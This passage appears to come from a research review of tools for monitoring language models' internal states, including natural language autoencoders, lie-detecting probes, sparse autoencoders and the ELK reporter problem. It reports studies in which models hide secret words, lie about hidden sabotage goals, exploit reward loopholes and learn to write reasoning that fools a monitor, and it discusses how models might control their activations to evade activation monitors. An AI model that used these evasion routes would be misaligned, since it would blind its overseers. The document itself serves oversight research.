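Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave activation differences to Anthropic's released NLAs. They first tested whether the verbalizers could handle arithmetic on activations, using analogies such as king − man + woman. At the most informative token, 80% to 87% of the explanations named the expected fourth word, and almost none named the subtracted one.

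They then compared the original models with versions trained to hide a secret word. Explanations of the differences recovered the word for most of these versions. They worked best at tokens before the user's message, so an auditor could find the word before the model had written anything. The released NLAs had never trained on differences, so the researchers gave two of them more reinforcement learning, with a bonus for naming the secret word. On words outside the training set, the success rate rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Qwen's explanations also became less likely to mention the concealment itself.

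A broader change was harder to identify. Three versions of Qwen had been trained on harmful advice, for example about risky investments, and an auditing agent had to work out the purpose of the training. On a scale from 1 to 5, its reports averaged 2.67 with NLA explanations, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 1.80 when the agent could only talk to the models. The Activation Difference Lens, which combines patching, the logit lens and steering and needs no training, scored highest, at 3.55. The NLA explanations tended to open with labels such as "Blog-style article tone", which the agent mistook for the main finding.

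The method needs access to the original model, and it can't reveal a problem that both models share. Reusing the original's NLA also works only if the fine-tuning was light. Reuse failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trillions more tokens of training, mostly on code.

### Probes for a known question

An overseer who already knows what question to ask can skip the natural-language summary and probe the model's activations directly. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements a model believes are false. Their 163,016 training transcripts mostly contained lies that anyone could spot by reading the conversation, such as a model denying something it had just done. Their strongest probe is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

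To monitor an agent, the researchers add a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer once with "Yes" and once with "No", and compare the probe's scores for the two. If the agent has been pursuing a hidden task, "No" is a lie. In one set of simulated sabotage tasks, the probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Language-model monitors take orders of magnitude more compute to run than the probe.

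In another test, two models both denied having a hidden goal in the same words, but one was telling the truth and the other was lying. The probe distinguished the lie from the true denial with an AUROC of 0.995. No reader could have done this from the transcript, and the probe had been trained mostly on lies that were visible in the text.

Training such probes takes a large labelled dataset, and most of the one used here was artificial. In longer coding episodes, general questions caused false alarms, so the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task. The probe is also meant to detect falsehoods, so it isn't designed to catch a model that tells only part of the truth, as Opus 4.6 did with the rigged tool.

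Probes can also show how much information a verbalizer omits. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes training the monitored model so that words from its context are easier to decode from its activations. On a very small model, this raised a new verbalizer's precision (the share of its stated words that were correct) from 6% to 44%. At the same recall, a probe on the same activations reached about 80% precision, so the verbalizer expressed only part of the information that the training had made available.

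### Sparse autoencoders and causal tests

A sparse autoencoder needs no question in advance, because it describes every activation with the same learned features, d_i:

$$h\approx\sum_i a_i d_i$$

The numbers a_i preserve how strongly each feature is present, which a sentence usually doesn't. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the features get their labels only afterward, when someone inspects them. These labels are short texts and can also be wrong. The list may also have no feature for the idea that matters, as in the audit of the model trained to exploit its reward model.

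Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think sparse autoencoders and probes may require little enough compute to use across an entire training run, and may be less likely to produce false information because they apply simple operations to the activation. But an NLA might recover information that these operations miss. When the researchers compared an NLA with sparse features, the features generally supported the NLA's claims, though the claims were often more specific.

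None of these readings establishes that a piece of information caused the behavior. The most direct test is to change something and run the model again. Karvonen and colleagues automated this with an agent that makes 5 to 15 edits to a prompt and samples new responses after each. An investigation costs about one to two dollars, or less than a tenth of that with cheaper models. In one case, a model had helped an employee get around a safety review, and the agent traced this to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold".

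Tests inside the model are harder to interpret when they fail. In the rabbit experiment, steering often changed Opus 4.6's rhyme. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text should be more precise, but it had no effect. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier researchers had located the plan. A failed intervention may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong layer.

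### Letting text propose and other tests check

Free text is most useful for suggesting questions that nobody had thought to ask. If explanations from several training episodes keep mentioning a grader, an auditor could collect clear examples with and without this theme, train a probe on them, and run it over every episode. The auditor could then remove references to scoring from some of the prompts to test whether they affect what the model does. These checks should use new transcripts, because a theme picked from thousands of explanations may fit the original transcripts by chance.

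An overseer who already has a specific question, such as whether the model is lying, doesn't need to wait until it comes up in an explanation. A probe can run all the time, and the auditor can use its alarms to choose the few tokens worth explaining.

This division of labor still depends on someone forming the right hypothesis. Denamganaï's probes could detect the influence of hints that the explanations never mentioned, but only because he knew about the hints and had labelled examples. If an explanation omits a fact that nobody suspects, nobody will build the probe or make the edit that would reveal it. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes partly avoid this problem because they can flag a lie about a goal that no one has guessed, but only if something prompts the model to deny having that goal.

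## Could a model's states come to have harmless-looking explanations?

A fact missing from one explanation may appear in the next. It would be worse if a model's harmful states regularly had harmless-looking explanations, because an overseer could read every explanation and see nothing wrong.

### Different states behind the same text

Activations can differ in far more ways than short texts can, so many activations must share the same or a very similar text. This does no harm if all the activations that share a text lead to the same behavior. But suppose a model reports an error when it has one activation and hides the error when it has another, and the verbalizer produces "the user is asking about trademark law" for both. The text is true and looks harmless in both cases, even though the model hides the error in one of them.

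Denamganaï treats truth as a many-to-many relation between activations and accounts of them. He measures how informative an account is by −log μ, where μ is the share of activations it is true of. "The model is processing text" is true of all activations, so it scores zero. An account that is true of one activation in eight scores three bits, but all three bits may describe only the text's topic.

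Let Y now stand for whether the model acts harmfully. Because the verbalizer sees only the activation, the residual information can be written as

$$I(Y;h\mid Z)=\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Y\mid h)\,\Vert\,p(Y\mid Z)\big)\Big]$$

Each term in the residual compares the chance of harm given one activation with the average chance across all activations described by the same text. The residual is above zero exactly when some text describes activations with different chances of harm.

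In the earlier example of a model that hides an error in half of its conversations, a text indicating that the model is reporting an error is wrong 30% of the time, averaged across two very different groups.

| What the activation indicates | Share of "reporting" texts | Chance of a hidden error |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 75% | 10% |
| Hiding | 25% | 90% |

Harmful states with harmless-looking explanations are almost guaranteed to exist. A verbalizer that samples its words gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, whatever the activation. If the activation carries any information about harm, the residual must then be above zero. So the proof doesn't establish whether harmless texts accompany harmful states once in a billion conversations or in a quarter of them. It also doesn't show that a real model would ever reach those states, since a model can only reach an activation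 by processing some text with the weights it has.

Denamganaï's hint experiment shows that a mild form of the problem can occur in practice. The explanations never mentioned the hint, whether or not it had changed the answer.

A model might come to have harmful states with harmless explanations by accident, through selection in training, or by deliberately controlling its activations.

### Accident

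The best short description in the three-component example omitted concealment only because that component had little variance. It would also have omitted a harmless fact with equally little variance. Accidental omissions therefore don't depend on whether a state is harmful, and a different layer, token or reader may well reveal what one explanation left out.

Some information may be hard to put into words even when there is little of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such information "unverbalizable" and give the example of a backdoor trigger that the model can't name. They are unsure whether NLAs would find safety-relevant information of this kind. They report that it hasn't been an obstacle in their audits so far, but this is weak reassurance, because auditors often wouldn't know what their tools had missed.

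Harmful and harmless states may also differ only slightly. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a 2022 competition on getting models to reveal what they know, describes a model that represents the world as a list of sentences. Inserting "not" into one sentence barely changes the list but reverses that sentence's meaning. A reader that tends to describe similar activations in similar words could easily miss that change.

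### A reporter that learns what people would believe

Training could also produce a reader that gives reassuring answers because people accept them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI would presumably have to represent the tampering to predict the video correctly, so its developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the AI knows.

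The developers can only train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases:

- The direct translator works out what the AI has represented and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video.

If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give identical answers and have the same training loss. If people make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss. For example, if people get 50 of 10,000 labels wrong, the direct translator disagrees with the labels 50 times, while the human simulator copies the mistakes and matches every label. When a theft involves tampering that no person could detect, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

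Better labels help only up to a point. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then reports what really happened. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that reasons as well as possible within human concepts, because the operator's tricks also come from those concepts. Christiano and colleagues then suppose that AI assistants teach people as much new science as they can. Their counterexample is tampering that relies on something the guard AI has learned but people and their assistants couldn't discover with a similar amount of computation.

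These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails, and they say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters ordinary training would produce. Their argument shows that good results on checkable questions can't establish which reporter was learned, but it doesn't show that the human simulator is likely.

Activation oracles resemble the reporter in this story because they learn from questions with known answers. NLAs differ because their main reward doesn't depend on human approval. But their warm start uses summaries that Claude wrote from the text alone, so the verbalizer begins by imitating what a reader of the text would infer. A judge who rewards accurate claims could make it imitate such a reader more closely. Denamganaï notes that any experiment that labels an account of an activation as true or false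 has either solved this problem or assumed it doesn't exist. His main test avoids the problem by using only facts that can be established from the conversation.

The idea behind NLAs came up in the 2022 competition. In the most common version of one popular strategy, developers would reward the reporter if its answers helped another AI guess the first AI's activations. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter could encode extra information in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Limiting the wording and requiring consistent answers would make this harder, but the reporter could still answer some questions either way without contradicting anything people can see. One of these could be whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter might then give whichever answer best helped the other AI guess the activations, even if it was false.

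NLAs trained on false descriptions are a partial real example, since they reconstructed states nearly as well as ordinary NLAs did. Tests of ordinary NLAs have found little sign of a private code, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think one would probably emerge under enough optimization pressure.

### What training did to written reasoning

Training could also change the monitored model instead of the verbalizer. If developers rewarded the model for having harmless-looking explanations, it could earn the same reward either by having no harmful plans or by representing harmful plans in a way that keeps them out of the explanations.

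The closest evidence comes from written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trained models from the Qwen2.5-7B family on three tasks, each with a loophole in its scoring:

- In the coding task, the model could pass two visible tests by storing the expected answers.
- In the math task, any negative number counted as correct.
- In the third task, the model translated theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The scoring checked only the syntax, so a valid but meaningless statement was enough.

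A monitor read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the model was using the loophole.

On the math and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the model was rewarded only for its score. The model wrote reasoning that looked genuine, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the loophole. The reasoning became harder to monitor by accident, since no reward had depended on it.

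When the researchers also rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell further on all three tasks. On the coding task, the model used the loophole less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then it learned to write reasoning that fooled the monitor and went back to the loophole.

The researchers' remedy was an extra reward for reasoning that helps predict the model's own output. For each prompt x, the model makes 16 attempts, each with its own reasoning r and output o. Before scaling, the reward is

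$$\log \pi(o\mid r,x)-\log\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o\mid r_k,x)$$

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the output. If an answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning but averages 20% across all 16 versions, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If the model answers −1 whatever its reasoning contains, −1 is equally likely after every version and the reward is zero. The reward therefore discourages reasoning unconnected to the answer, and nobody has to label answers as honest or dishonest.

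With this addition, the monitor stayed accurate on the coding and math tasks, but somewhat less consistently on Lean. The model stopped using the loophole in coding, never used it in math, and used it much less in Lean. A separate language model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning how completely it accounted for the answer.

| Reward | Coding | Math | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
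| Task score and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Both, plus the link to the output | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The same judge scored the reasoning above 3.9 out of 4 for legibility in all nine cases, so the text was easy to follow even when it misled the monitor. Coverage wasn't a reliable warning either, because on the math task it rose under pressure from the monitor while the monitor's accuracy fell.

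The researchers made the loopholes easy to find by first training the coding model on a few examples of cheating and by putting hints in the math prompts. Their results therefore don't show how often a model would discover a loophole by itself. The remedy also has limits. When Anwar and colleagues told a larger model that its evaluator favored reasoning that made the answer predictable, its reasoning contained the answer at least twice in 55.1% of cases, up from 3.8%. A judge saw deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases, but the model had clearly adapted to the description of the reward.

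A model writes its own reasoning, so training can change those words directly. The explanations of its internal states come from another model, so training could affect those explanations only by changing the activations. This might slow selection for harmless-looking explanations, but it wouldn't remove the incentive for them.

### How far models can control their own activations

Deliberate control wouldn't require training on explanations, but the model would have to change its activations on purpose. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Claude models have this ability. The models had to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Lindsey measured how closely their activations as they wrote the sentence matched a vector for that word.

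The match was stronger when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to, but in both cases it was above the level for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling the model to do it. In some models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the word's representation faded to the ordinary level by the last layer and had practically no effect on the output. Someone reading only the last layer would probably have missed the word, even though it could have been found in a middle layer.

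Lindsey suggests a fairly simple mechanism, in which attention may carry the word forward from the prompt while the instruction marks it as more or less worth attending to. Controlling whether one word is represented is also much easier than hiding a plan while still using it.

In later experiments, Li, Xiong and colleagues (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025) gave models feedback by showing them sentences with labels computed from the models' own activations, then asked them for a new sentence that would get a particular label. The models succeeded, but Aoki and colleagues (2026) objected that the models could have learned from the examples which kinds of sentence get each label, without any access to their activations.

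Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. A model wrote a sentence, received a score computed from its activations, and tried to raise or lower the score over 20 turns. Gemma-4-31B shifted its scores by 24 points in the intended direction, on a scale where nearly all ordinary sentences fall within a range of about 100 points. But it could shift other models' scores by similar amounts when it wrote sentences for them to process, so its success seems to have come from choosing suitable sentences.

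The researchers then fixed the sentence, so that a model could change its score only by processing the same words differently. Seven of ten open models showed no control over their scores. For the other three, scores differed by up to 2 points between attempts to raise them and attempts to lower them.

In the test most relevant to oversight, eight models repeated sentences that a safety monitor would flag, such as a deceptive answer, and tried to change the monitor's score. None learned to lower it, although one could raise it. Letting the models reason in writing first didn't help them lower it. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that this kind of control may not yet threaten activation monitors, but their models had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones could perform differently. However, researchers have trained models to evade activation monitors.

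Fooling a verbalizer would be a different task from changing a score. In ordinary monitoring, the model receives neither its explanations nor feedback on them. Any information that its later steps depend on would also have to remain somewhere in its activations, so another instrument might still detect a plan that is missing from an explanation.

### Replies, and what they leave open

A verbalizer can leave out signs of concealment even if it has no reason to protect the model it describes. In the three-component example, the omission of the concealment component had nothing to do with motive, and it would occur even if the verbalizer had inherited nothing from the monitored model. The verbalizer is trained separately, and its reward doesn't depend on how the monitored model behaves or whether anyone approves of it, which is a good answer to the worry that a dishonest model will simply lie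 about itself. But the separation isn't complete, because the verbalizer usually starts as a copy of the monitored model and may inherit its inability to put some things into words.

Another reply is that reconstruction rewards the verbalizer for reporting whatever varies. If harmful states differ from harmless ones, mentioning the difference should improve the reconstruction. How much it improves depends on the size of the difference and how often it occurs. If harmful states make up a share p of activations and differ from the rest by a distance s along one direction, they add

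$$p(1-p)s^2$$

to the variance. With p = 0.5 and s = 1, this is 0.25, the same as the concealment component. With p = 0.01, it is about 0.01, so a reader that missed every harmful state would have almost the same FVE as one that missed none.

Even if a model rarely hides errors, the verbalizer won't necessarily omit them. Rarity doesn't reduce the distance s, so mentioning a hidden error could still improve the reconstruction considerably. But the verbalizer can only learn to do this if its training includes such activations. About 95% of the text that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to train their Claude NLAs resembled ordinary pretraining text, and the rest came from the training transcripts of earlier Claude models. Probably little of it showed an agent hiding an error in the middle of a long task. If s is small, even frequent examples may not help, because other details will improve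 the reconstruction more.

A developer can also retrain the verbalizer when the monitored model changes. This would help if fine-tuning had moved familiar information to a new direction that the old verbalizer couldn't read. But retraining may often be unnecessary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, although they didn't study this carefully. Torrielli and colleagues also point out that training a new verbalizer for each fine-tuned copy would cost more than the audit.

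Retraining the verbalizer on the same kind of text with the same reward wouldn't change which facts are worth mentioning, so small differences would still count for little. If developers kept rewarding the model for harmless explanations, each new verbalizer would catch some of the states that its predecessor had missed, but the model's training would then favor states that both missed. Subtracting the original model's activations, or adding labelled examples of the behavior, would do more to help the verbalizer report low-variance information, because either would change which facts are worth mentioning.

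### Safeguards

The most direct protection against selection is to keep explanations out of the monitored model's reward. Developers would also have to watch for indirect selection, such as deleting training episodes with alarming explanations or choosing the version of a model whose explanations look best. Choosing one of eight versions applies far less pressure than a reward at every training step, but repeated choices add up.

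Developers can still act on what they learn from explanations, as Anthropic's researchers did when references to Russian led them to faulty training examples. Removing such examples addresses the source of the behavior, whereas penalizing explanations that mention Russian could teach the model to represent Russian differently.

Anwar and colleagues' remedy is a harder case because it rewards text that the monitor reads. But the reward is for being informative, rather than for looking harmless. A similar reward for explanations might make a model easier to understand, but developers would need to test this with a reader that played no part in the training.

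That is one reason to hold back some readers. Developers could train an additional NLA or probe, keep its results out of every training decision, and use it only to check the finished model. If its results showed signs of deception where the usual reader's showed none, the model might have adapted to the usual reader. The held-back reader should use another layer, other training text or a different method, because an exact copy would miss the same things. It also becomes a little less independent each time developers change the model in response to its results.

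Comparing several instruments helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three instruments misses 20% of harmful states. If their failures are independent, only 0.8% of harmful states escape all three. If none of the three can detect a particular 10% of harmful states, and their remaining failures are independent, about 10% escape all three. NLAs and sparse autoencoders both learn by reconstructing activations, so both may overlook low-variance information. Probes trained on labelled lies don't depend on variance in the same way, and neither do experiments that test how changing the prompt affects the model's behavior.

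Christiano and colleagues wouldn't be satisfied with several different instruments, because they want a method that works in the worst case. In their example of an AI guarding a diamond, they consider it sensible to install many independent sensors, but the sensors might all fail against a sufficiently capable AI, and they would rather not have to keep adding more. For current models, which showed so little control over their activations in Baldelli and colleagues' tests, several different instruments are a more practical defense.

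Developers can also look for warning signs during training. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, when the model was under pressure to satisfy the monitor, the link between its reasoning and output fell along with the monitor's accuracy. The rank correlation between the strength of this link and the monitor's accuracy was 0.93 on the coding task and 0.87 on the math task, but −0.1 on Lean, so developers can't rely on this measure alone. For explanations, they could choose a few safety questions with known answers and regularly compare a probe on the activations with a monitor that reads the explanations. If the probe kept its accuracy while the monitor lost it, the information would still be in the activations but would no longer reach the monitor.
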